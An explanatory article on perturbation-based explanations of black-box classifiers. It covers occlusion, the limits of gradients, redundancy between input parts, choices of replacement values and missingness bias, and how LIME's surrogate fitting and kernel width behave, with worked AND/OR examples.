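# Explaining Black-Box Classifiers by Perturbing Their Inputs: LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Their Limits

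## What a perturbation explanation is

A perturbation explanation describes which parts of an input affected a machine-learning classifier's prediction. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class, usually a probability, and predicts the class with the highest score. To explain one prediction, an investigator removes or alters part of the input, runs the classifier on the altered version, and measures how much the predicted class's score changes. A large drop is evidence that the score depended on that part.

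The procedure treats the classifier as a black box, a model whose output anyone can observe for any input they choose but whose inner workings play no role in the analysis. Those workings may be a trade secret, or they may be open to inspection but too complicated to help much, as in a neural network with millions of adjustable weights. A method that uses only inputs and outputs is model-agnostic, meaning that it applies to any classifier. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, gave a practical reason for wanting this. Organisations replace their models, and if the explanation method fits only one type of model, users have to get used to a new kind of explanation each time.

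### One photograph and one comment

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested a neural network on a photograph of a Pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, with a tennis ball. They had trained the network on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top label for this photograph was "Pomeranian". To find out whether the network was responding to the dog or only to the surroundings, they covered one region of the picture with a grey square, recorded the probability of "Pomeranian", then moved the square and repeated the measurement. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

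The same approach works on text. In Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, a spam filter for YouTube comments gives "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam score of 0.99. Molnar lists five altered versions of the comment, each missing one to three words. The two versions that keep "channel!" still score 0.99, and the three without it score 0.17. No other word appears in both high-scoring versions and in none of the low-scoring ones.

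In both cases the result is an attribution, a number for each part's contribution to one score. Attributions can be negative. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

Both results are also local explanations, meaning they describe the classifier's behaviour only near one input. The grey square shows that the dog's face mattered in this photograph, but not that faces matter in every photograph the network calls a Pomeranian. Conversely, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that is important to the model overall may be unimportant in a particular case. For example, Molnar's spam filter gives the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy" a score of 0.17, and deleting any one word does not change the predicted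 class, so every word gets an attribution of zero.

### Occlusion

What Zeiler and Fergus did to the photograph goes by the name of occlusion, and it is the simplest perturbation method. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) writes it as a formula. If f(x) is the score for the full input x, the attribution of part i is

R_i = f(x) − f(x without part i),

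where "without" means, in that paper, that the part's values become zero. For an image, the investigator moves the square in fixed steps from left to right and from top to bottom, and colours each position by the drop it caused. The result is a heat map of the picture, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes.

Each position of the square requires one query, meaning one run of the model on one input. Zeiler and Fergus's network took images of 224 by 224 pixels. A square 16 pixels wide, moved 16 pixels at a time, would have 14 positions in each direction, so a full map would take 196 queries, plus one for the untouched image. Overlapping positions give a finer map but require more queries.

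Zeiler and Fergus concluded from their heat maps that the network was locating the objects in the scene. They showed three photographs, which is weak evidence for a general claim about a network with 1,000 classes. But the other two photographs show why it is useful to measure the output directly. Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the internal feature map that responded most strongly to each image, and anyone relying on it alone would have misidentified what the score depended on in both photographs. In a photograph of a car, the feature map responded to the lettering on the car, while the score was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph of a dog with people, the feature map responded to the faces, while the score depended on the dog.

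### Why not use the gradient?

Getting a heat map from the gradient takes much less computation than occlusion. The gradient measures, for each pixel, how fast the class score would change if that pixel's value changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed taking the size of the gradient at each pixel (the largest of the three colour channels) and displaying the result as a saliency map. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes the whole gradient, whereas occlusion needs hundreds of queries. The technique is still standard material, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

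That reading runs into trouble with the simplest classifier there is. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w·x + b.

A linear classifier's gradient with respect to its input is its weight vector w, which is the same for every image. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) concluded that a map of this gradient therefore cannot show what mattered in a particular image.

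A case with two pixels makes it concrete. Let the weights be 3 and 1, and let b be zero. One image has pixel values (0, 5) and scores 5; another has values (2, 0) and scores 6. The gradient is (3, 1) both times. Yet in the first image the whole score came from the second pixel, and in the second image it all came from the first. Occlusion gets this right. Setting pixel i to zero lowers a linear score by exactly w_i x_i, so the drops are 0 and 5 for the first image, and 6 and 0 for the second. (The zero is doing some work here. With a replacement value r_i in place of zero, the drop would be w_i(x_i − r_i), and the attributions would be different.)

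Simonyan and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same linear case. They thought it obvious that the size of each weight defined the importance of its pixel. Andrea Vedaldi is an author of both papers, so this is partly a change of mind. The two papers also use different ideas of importance. The weights show which pixels matter to the class in general and where a small change would move the score most, but they cannot explain the score of one particular image, which is the purpose of a local explanation.

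A deep network is nonlinear, so its gradient varies from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi hold that this reduces the problem without removing it, and they suggest that the problem is one reason saliency maps look diffuse, with strong responses in regions that contain nothing obviously relevant. Nonlinearity also introduces another problem, saturation, where the score has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, gives an example equivalent to the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the slope is about 0.034, so the gradient makes the feature look nearly irrelevant, yet setting x to zero lowers the score from about 0.993 to 0.

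Gradient-based explanations also require a gradient to exist. Molnar's spam filter is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on word counts, so its score changes in jumps and has no useful slope anywhere. Deleting a word, however, works as well on a tree as on a neural network.

### Seeing and doing

Two things are correlated when they tend to be observed together. An intervention sets one thing to a chosen value from outside, so that one can see whether anything else changes as a result. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with systematically studying the difference between observing and intervening, as well as a further step, imagining what would have happened otherwise. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, especially emphasizes the assumptions that every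 causal conclusion needs.

Deleting "channel!" from a comment intervenes only on the text that goes into the spam filter. Robnik-Šikonja (2018) explains in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* that perturbation methods try to capture the causal relation between a given model's inputs and outputs, while the true causal relations behind the data typically stay hidden.

A result like Molnar's is a fact about the model, in this case that the filter's score falls when "channel!" is deleted. Whether "channel!" appeared mostly in spam among the 1,956 comments in Molnar's dataset is a question about the data, which one could settle by counting. Whether the word has any lasting connection with spamming, so that a filter could rely on it next year or on another website, is a question about the world, and deleting words from comments cannot answer it.

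### Two parts, two classifiers

Even the narrowest question, about the model alone, is harder to answer than it seems from the Pomeranian example. To see why, suppose an input has two parts, A and B. An AND classifier gives a score of 1 only if both parts are present, while an OR classifier gives a score of 1 if at least one is.

| Parts present | AND score | OR score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
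| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion explains the input that has both parts by removing one part at a time. For AND, removing either A or B takes the score from 1 to 0, so both drops are 1. For OR, removing either part leaves the other in place and the score stays at 1, so both drops are 0.

In the OR example, removing A alone does not change the score, and neither does removing B alone. This does not make them irrelevant, since the score depends on A and B and on nothing else. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with a quiz in which someone who knows logic gives the value of "1 OR 1", then answers again with the first value hidden. The answer is the same, so the first value seems irrelevant. By symmetry the second does too, which leaves nothing to account for the answer. A classifier that ignored its input and always returned 1 would also give zero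 for both inputs, so occluding single parts cannot distinguish it from OR.

The AND numbers are also odd, but less so. Each drop equals the entire score of 1, so the two drops add up to 2. They correctly describe what happens when each part is removed, but they make no sense as shares of the total score.

Removing parts one at a time fails when they are redundant, meaning that one can stand in for another. Interaction between parts does little harm by itself. Robnik-Šikonja gives the example of a classifier whose output depends on whether the number of ones among three yes-or-no attributes is odd or even, so the effect of each attribute depends on the other two. A fourth attribute has no effect. Hiding any of the three, by averaging over both its possible values, lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, while hiding the fourth leaves it at 1. One-at-a-time removal therefore identifies exactly the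 three attributes that matter.

Real inputs are often redundant. A photograph may show two dogs, and a spam comment may contain two suspicious words. Redundancy can also be built into a neural network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network whose output levels off once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 does not change the output. The gradient is also zero, so using gradients instead does not solve the problem.

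The obvious remedy is to remove parts in combination. Two parts give only four combinations, all listed in the table above, but the 196 patches in the earlier example give 2^196, or about 10^59, which is too many to run. The later methods differ from occlusion in large part in how they choose which combinations to try and how they summarize the results in a form a person can read.

### From occlusion to a family of methods

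Hiding one value at a time was applied to tables a little earlier than to images. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a version for tables in 2008. Hiding values singly can miss an OR, where either of two values is enough to produce the prediction, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper averages over combinations of values. For images, Zeiler and Fergus circulated occlusion in November 2013 and published it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2014. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the scores of many altered inputs. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi introduced meaningful perturbation, which searches for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score. The same year, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced SHAP, which builds on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a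 payoff among players.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 of these methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the effects. In principle, any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces known failures to particular choices of replacement or perturbation, among other causes.

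Covert and colleagues' three choices settle how to produce an explanation. Someone who means to rely on it has two more things to do afterwards, which gives the task this order:

1. Divide the input into parts, and decide what to put where a removed part was. Grey squares and deleted words are only two of the options.
2. Pick the score to explain. It need not belong to the winning class; one can just as well ask what in the photograph supports "tennis ball".
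3. Choose a method, which fixes the combinations of parts to remove and the way to turn the resulting scores into attributions or a region.
4. Check that the explanation comes out the same on a second run, and that it matches what the model does.
5. Decide whether the result supports a claim about the model, the data or the world.

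## Choosing the parts of the input and what replaces them

Before any perturbation method can run, an investigator has to list the parts of the input and fix a rule for removing them. Suppose there are d parts. A mask z is a list of d numbers, where 1 keeps a part and 0 removes it, and the rule Φ turns the input x and a mask into an altered input Φ(x, z). For this one input, the classifier becomes a function of the mask alone:

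v(z) = f(Φ(x, z)).

In the framework of Covert and colleagues, the removal rule and the choice of score together define a function v, with one value for each of the 2^d combinations of the input's d parts. The explanation depends on the classifier only through v. If badly chosen parts or a misleading replacement distort v, trying more masks only describes the distorted function more precisely.

### Superpixels

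A 224-by-224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and removing just one rarely has a visible effect. The parts are therefore usually superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and brightness. By default, LIME's software makes them with the quickshift algorithm, which treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. Pixels that are close together and alike form dense clumps in this space. Quickshift links each pixel to its nearest neighbour in a denser spot, then cuts the links that are too long. Each group of pixels that remains linked becomes one superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, counted about 60 superpixels per photograph on average.

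The attributions depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated them for a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise, with black as the replacement. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel an attribution of 1. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1).

LIME keeps or removes each part at random, with equal probability. When it weights all the altered images about equally, a part's attribution is the average score with the part kept minus the average score with it removed. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 if a whole shape is visible and 0 otherwise, and the shape spans p superpixels. Removing any one of these superpixels gives a score of 0, and keeping it gives 1 only if the other p−1 are also kept, which has probability 1/2^(p−1). If the shape spans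 three superpixels, each therefore gets an attribution of about 1/4. Even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel, the attribution of the first drops by half.

Some properties of an image don't belong to any single superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain. Removing one superpixel leaves the tone in all the others. By default, LIME fills each removed superpixel with its own average colour. The average of a sepia patch is sepia, so the photograph would keep its tone even if every superpixel were removed. To find the cause, an investigator would have to treat the colouring of the whole picture as a part.

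### Words and columns

For text, the parts are usually words. LIME treats each distinct word as one part, so removing "good" removes every "good" in the text. Ribeiro and colleagues use words even when the classifier itself works on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret. This choice ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same parts. If a classifier responds to "not good" as a phrase, separate attributions for "not" and "good" describe its behavior poorly.

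In a table, the natural part to alter is a column, but a column can often be encoded in more than one way. Many classifiers need a category such as occupation recoded as yes-or-no columns, one for each occupation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that in a standard census dataset this would give occupation 15 separate attributions. Altering the 15 columns independently would also produce rows with two occupations or none.

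Numerical columns raise a similar problem. By default, LIME's software divides each column's values into four bins holding about equal numbers of training rows, and explains the prediction by which bin a value falls in. The explanation therefore doesn't reflect differences between values in the same bin, such as two ages.

Patel ran a controlled experiment on binning one column, age. The classifier was a random forest of 200 decision trees that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel trained it once and kept it fixed, then replaced each age in its input with the midpoint of that age's bin. The six versions used 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. The version with three equal-width bins set the age of everyone under about 41 to 29. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in every version, using LIME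 (with its own binning switched off) and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP for black boxes. Both methods sample at random, so Patel also reran both on unchanged data to measure how much the attributions vary by chance.

KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its chance variation across the six versions. LIME's changed by more than its chance variation in only two versions, both with three bins. The forest's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people had an unusually large change in KernelSHAP's age attribution but kept the same predicted class. The ranking of the columns hardly changed, and in the median case the three most important columns stayed the same.

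These results don't show that LIME is sturdier than KernelSHAP. LIME's attributions varied about five times as much between reruns, relative to the total attribution, so chance could have hidden a real effect of binning. Some of the change in KernelSHAP's attributions is also legitimate. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, binning amounts to explaining the same forest for a person whose age has changed, against a background of other people with binned ages. The experiment covered one column, one dataset and one model, so the exact factors won't carry over to other settings. But the result is a reason to trust the ranking in such an explanation more than the sizes of the attributions.

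### Constant colour, noise and blur

Words can simply be deleted, but an image classifier usually needs a value for every pixel. Fong and Vedaldi describe three simple replacements. Let x(u) be the original value of pixel u, and let the mask m(u) run from 1 (keep) to 0 (remove), with values in between for partial removal. The altered pixel is

- constant colour: m(u) x(u) + (1 − m(u)) μ
- noise: m(u) x(u) + (1 − m(u)) η(u)
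- blur: Σ_v g_s(v − u) x(v), with s = σ (1 − m(u)).

Here μ is an average colour and η(u) is a random value drawn separately for each pixel. In the blur formula, g_s is a bell-shaped set of weights with a spread of s pixels, so the new value is a weighted average of the pixels around u. Fong and Vedaldi set the maximum spread σ to 10, which blurs a photograph heavily. Their printed formula has s = σ m(u), which would blur the pixels to be kept and leave the removed ones sharp. The version above corrects this, so that where m(u) = 1 the spread is zero and the pixel is unchanged.

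### Parts that resemble their replacement

For a linear classifier, occluding one pixel lowers the score by weight × (pixel value − replacement value). Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, as the number of samples grows, LIME's attribution for a superpixel approaches the sum of these drops over its pixels.

Suppose a superpixel has two pixels with values 4 and 6, both with weight 3, so they contribute 3 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 30 to the score. Replacing both with black (zero) gives an attribution of 30. Replacing both with their average, 5, gives 3 × (−1) + 3 × 1 = 0. Replacement with the average gives zero whenever the weights are equal across the superpixel, because it leaves the total brightness unchanged.

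Black is also a flawed replacement, because it cannot show whether a classifier relies on a region that is already black. Blacking out such a region leaves the image unchanged, so the score cannot change. Garreau and Mardaoui explained a linear model, applied to a handwritten digit, with weights that grew towards the lower right corner. One superpixel in that region was entirely black and received an attribution of zero despite its large weights. This is defensible for a linear score, since pixels with value zero add nothing, but it would be a serious error for a classifier that detects something dark, such as the pupil of an eye.

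In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME with eight replacement colours on a photograph of a band-aid. The colours included black and the average colours of the superpixel, the neighbouring superpixels and the whole image. None of the eight explanations ranked the band-aid as the most important superpixel. They say that LIME has trouble when the replacement is close to the original colour or when the outline of the filled area reveals what was there.

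### When the score reflects the grey

A replacement that differs strongly from the original can itself change the score. An image classifier learns from whole photographs, so a photograph with grey holes is off-distribution, unlike anything in its training data. When a grey square covers the dog's face and the score for "Pomeranian" falls, it may have fallen because the face is hidden or because the square is there.

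Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how large this effect can be in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs and tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. When they blacked out a random half of each image, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. In one example, it labeled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. These labels make some sense as descriptions of a picture full of black squares, but not of a flatworm.

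The pattern of errors suggests that the black squares caused wrong answers, although lost information could explain some of them. The predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the network's new labels were mostly unrelated to its original ones. They call this missingness bias, and also found it with other fill colours and with superpixels.

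The bias carries over into explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on 10,000 images with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full. For each pair of colours, they compared which patches LIME ranked as most important. On ResNet-50, the overlap was barely greater than between randomly generated explanations, so changing the fill colour largely changed the explanation of the same prediction.

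Blur reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Blurring a part of the image also removes it only partly, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the class of a photograph after blurring all of it.

They had more success with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so an investigator can leave out the tokens of the removed patches without replacing them. With half the tokens gone, predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when a label did change, the new one was usually related to the old. But this requires access to the network's internals, which someone who can only send in images doesn't have. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also helped, but an explanation of the retrained network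 may not hold for the original.

More recent work deals with the same problem. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant regions of a medical image pushes a classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. The paper proposes adjusting the classifier's output probabilities, which works on a black box. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways of removing parts of the input to a model that answers questions about images: black, grey, blur, two kinds of substitute token, and blocking the model's attention to the removed token. It adopts attention blocking because black pixels still carry information.

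### Plausible replacements

For tables, the usual remedy is to keep some of the person's columns, fill in the rest from another row, and average the score over many such rows. The borrowed values are real, but they can combine into an unrealistic person, such as Patel's example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that classify movement, notes that the same practice can give a human skeleton anatomically impossible motion. One refinement is to borrow from the most similar recordings. Another is to train a generative model, which produces new data resembling its training data, to predict the hidden values from the visible ones.

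Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, applied the second idea to photographs. They define the score without a region as

f(kept) = average of f(kept, fill), over fills drawn from p(fill | kept),

where p(fill | kept) is the probability of each possible content of the region given the rest of the picture. Nobody knows this distribution exactly, so a generative model stands in for it, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation can only be as good as that model.

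Chang and colleagues got mixed results when they used six kinds of fill to produce importance maps for 50,000 photographs. One test crops the image to the highlighted area and gives a lower, better score when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. The strongest generative model scored −0.02, against 0.73 for random noise and 0.84 for the average colour. The other test checks whether the map matches a box that people drew around the object. The same generative model had the highest error of the six, 57.0%, against 50.8% for noise. A box placed in the middle of every image, covering half of it, did better than either, at 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that a good map need not cover the whole object, since a classifier may need only a small area of it, or something in the background. That is reasonable, but it means the case for generated fills rests mainly on the first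 test.

Lindl and colleagues tested a newer generative model, LaMa, inside LIME. They measured how far altered photographs were from real ones by comparing their statistics inside a neural network. The distance was 6.7 with LaMa, 30.5 with LIME's average colours and 56.5 with DeepFill, an older generative model, so a generated fill is not always more realistic than a flat colour. On the cropping test, over 100 images, LaMa's best setting scored −1.82 and ordinary LIME −1.63, a small gap relative to the variation between images. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa and 4 without, and explanations with LaMa were slightly less consistent from run to run. But LIME with LaMa did find the band-aid that it had missed with all eight colours.

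A realistic replacement can also restore what the mask was meant to remove. In one of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, the mask left thin traces of three rose hips at its edges, and LaMa used them to paint the rose hips back in. Enlarging the masked area by a few pixels fixed this. But a generative model can also infer a missing part from the rest of the object. If it paints a dog's face back in based on the body, the score stays high even if the classifier depends heavily on faces. The result then measures what the face adds to what the body already implies, rather than whether the classifier uses the face.

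Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps, produce still more realistic fills. Lindl and colleagues decided against them because generating the 1,000 altered images that LIME typically needs per explanation would take too much computation. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone photographs. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to test finished explanations. It replaces the highlighted pixels with content from the classifier's second-choice class and checks whether the prediction changes to that class. It replaces at most half the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object. Stable Diffusion also draws some closely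 related classes badly.

### Using only real data

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, propose to avoid altered inputs altogether. They argue that an explanation is valid only if it rests on unmodified data from the distribution the classifier works on, which rules out LIME and the usual forms of SHAP. Their method, DFAX, takes the classifier's existing predictions for a dataset and scores each column by

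(how common this value is among rows with the same predicted class) − (how common it is among all other rows).

If the classifier predicts a high income for a 45-year-old, age gets a high score when ages near 45 are common among predicted high earners and rare among everyone else. DFAX needs no further queries, and it ranked first or second on nine of ten datasets. The main test replaced the most important features first and tracked how far the predicted class's score fell. The average class score was 0.32 for DFAX, 0.52 for SHAP and 0.57 for a random ordering, where lower is better.

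The test behind those results replaced features with random noise, so it relied on the off-distribution inputs that Li and Ting object to. They answer that their rule applies to building explanations, not to testing them. But if a classifier's response to noise is irrelevant to its normal behaviour, it is hard to see why that response should be used to judge which explanation is best.

The larger problem is that DFAX scores columns without changing the classifier's input. If two columns always match and the classifier uses only one of them, both get the same score. DFAX also scores each column separately. In the earlier odd-or-even example, the values of each of the three attributes can be equally common in both classes, so all three would score zero, although removing them one at a time identifies them. DFAX can show which values are typical of a predicted class, but finding which ones the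 classifier uses still requires changing the input.

The table lists common choices for each type of input, with the main risk of each.

| Input | Usual part | Replacement | Known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Superpixel or square patch | Grey, black or average colour | The score may reflect the fill; a part close to the fill colour gets little credit |
| Image | Superpixel or square patch | Blur | The removed part may still be recognisable |
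| Image | Superpixel or square patch | Generated content | The generative model may restore what was removed |
| Text | Distinct word | Deletion | Word order and phrases drop out of the explanation |
| Table | Column, sometimes binned | Values from other rows | Impossible combinations; attributions that depend on the bins |

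## Fitting a simple model around one prediction (LIME)

A typical input has too many masks (2^d) to query them all, so LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) queries a few thousand random ones and fits a simple formula to their scores, v(z). The formula is a surrogate model, which imitates the black box near one input, and its coefficients serve as the attributions. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the method by January 2025.

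### The objective and the algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) (v(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the sampled masks. Each term is the squared gap between the black box's score and the surrogate's prediction, multiplied by a weight π(z) that is larger when the altered input is closer to the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree, because otherwise the best surrogate could be as hard to read as the black box.

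In principle g can be any readable model, but Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear one:

g(z) = b_0 + b_1 z_1 + … + b_d z_d.

Each coefficient b_j is the amount that part j adds to the surrogate's prediction when it is present. The weight is

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the altered input and the original, and σ is the kernel width. An altered input at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02. The penalty Ω is infinite if more than K coefficients differ from zero and nothing otherwise, so it simply limits the explanation to K parts.

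The algorithm in the 2016 paper runs as follows:

1. Draw a random mask by choosing first how many parts to keep and then which ones.
2. Build the altered input, query the black box, and record the score.
3. Compute the weight from the distance to the original.
4. Repeat until there are N samples.
5. Choose K parts with the Lasso, a linear fit with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which drives many of them to exactly zero.
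6. Refit the surrogate on those K parts by weighted least squares, and show the coefficients as a list or as highlighted words or patches.

LIME uses Lasso to choose the K parts approximately, because finding the best K exactly would mean comparing a huge number of possible sets. The time needed for an explanation depends on N and on the time per query, but not on the size of the training data. In 2016, with N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees, and around ten minutes to explain one image classification by Inception, a large neural network. Hardware is faster now, but LIME still needs thousands of queries, while occlusion with a coarse grid needs about two hundred.

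### What the software does by default

The public LIME software departs from the paper in several ways, and most published explanations depend on its defaults. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the image version draws 1,000 samples, keeping each superpixel with probability 1/2, and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients. Ridge shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, so every superpixel has a nonzero coefficient, and users typically highlight the superpixels with the five largest positive coefficients. The default penalty is so small relative to 1,000 samples that ordinary least squares gives nearly the same coefficients.

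Distance in the image version is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the mask and a mask of all ones. If a fraction t of the parts is missing, the distance is 1 − √(1−t) and the weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1−t))² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25 by default.

The kernel width here is ν. Because of the extra factor of 2, a width of 0.25 in the software is not equivalent to a width of 0.25 in the paper's formula.

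The versions of LIME for text and tables have other settings. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes those for text in detail, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) does the same for tables.

| Version | Samples | How it alters the input | Distance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | Keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2 | Cosine | 0.25 |
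| Text | 5,000 | Deletes a random number of distinct words | Cosine | 0.25 (entered as 25) |
| Tables | 5,000 | Redraws each column from one of four bins, chosen at random | Square root of the number of columns that land in a different bin | √(0.75d) |

In a table with d columns, a sampled row that differs in k bins has a weight of exp(−k / (1.5d)). Even a row that differs in every column has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a row that matches in all of them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default width as 0.75√d, which would reduce the weight of the completely different row to 0.41. Either way, the weighting hardly confines the explanation to similar rows. The explanation is local mostly because each column is coded as "same bin as this person" or "different bin".

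Users also change the defaults. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 samples and a width of 0.1. A reported width means little without the distance measure, and two explanations labelled "LIME" may use very different neighbourhoods.

### AND and OR by hand

The two-part classifiers from the discussion of occlusion illustrate the effect of the kernel width. With only parts A and B, there are four masks, so we can fit the surrogate to all of them and avoid sampling noise. The calculation below also omits the small ridge penalty.

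Start with equal weights, as if the kernel were infinitely wide. The masks are balanced, so the coefficient of A is the average score with A present minus the average score with A absent. For AND, that is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. For OR, it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Part B gets the same value by symmetry, and the fitted surrogates are

- AND: g = −0.25 + 0.5 z_A + 0.5 z_B
- OR: g = 0.25 + 0.5 z_A + 0.5 z_B.

Each surrogate is off by 0.25 on each of the four masks, so its squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared deviations of the scores from their mean add up to 0.75. R-squared, the share of the variation that the surrogate accounts for, is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3 in both cases. The two classifiers behave in opposite ways when one part is missing, yet they get identical attributions and an identical measure of fit. The surrogates differ only in the constant term, which is not attached to any part.

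With the image software's default width, the mask that keeps both parts has a weight of 1, and the masks that keep one part have a weight of 0.50 each. The mask that removes both has a weight of exp(−8), or about 0.0003, so it barely affects the fit. The surrogate has two coefficients and a constant, so it can match the scores of the other three masks. For OR, those scores are 1, 1 and 1, which the surrogate matches with coefficients of 0 and a constant of 1. For AND, they are 1, 0 and 0, which requires a coefficient of 1 for each part and a constant of −1. With the fourth mask included, the coefficients are 0.001 for OR and 0.999 for AND.

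| Kernel width ν | Each AND coefficient | Each OR coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The narrow kernel gives the same result as occlusion, so it also makes the OR classifier look like one that ignores its input. The wide kernel avoids this problem but gives AND and OR the same coefficients. Both results are valid. The narrow kernel measures the effect of removing one part from an otherwise intact input, and the wide kernel measures what a part adds on average when the other parts are randomly present or absent. Reporting only one result leaves out information that the two provide together. They separate the two classifiers because widening the kernel lowers the AND coefficients from 1 to 0.5 and raises the OR coefficients from 0 to 0.5.

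In the default software, the width affects only the weights in the final fit, so an investigator can compare several widths by refitting the simple model to the same stored scores, without extra queries.

A low R-squared can mean either that the surrogate fits badly or that the score barely changes near the input. At the default width, R-squared is 0.999 for AND and close to 0 for OR, although the surrogate's weighted error is tiny in both cases. The OR score barely varies among the masks that carry weight, so there is almost no variation to explain.

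### The same width with more parts

With the default width of 0.25, LIME does not give the same answer as occlusion on a real photograph. If the photograph has 60 superpixels and a coin flip decides whether to keep each one, about 97% of samples keep between 22 and 38 of them. A sample that loses exactly half its superpixels has a weight of 0.50, however many there are, and weights across this range run only from about 0.29 to 0.72. The fit therefore depends on nearly all the samples, and none of them resembles the original with a single patch missing.

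Suppose the classifier applies AND or OR to two of the 60 superpixels and ignores the rest. At the default kernel width, the coefficients of those two are about 0.51 for AND and 0.49 for OR, nearly the same as with an infinitely wide kernel. The default width reproduced occlusion for two parts, but it produces broad averages for 60. The superpixel algorithm, as well as the kernel, therefore affects how local an image explanation is.

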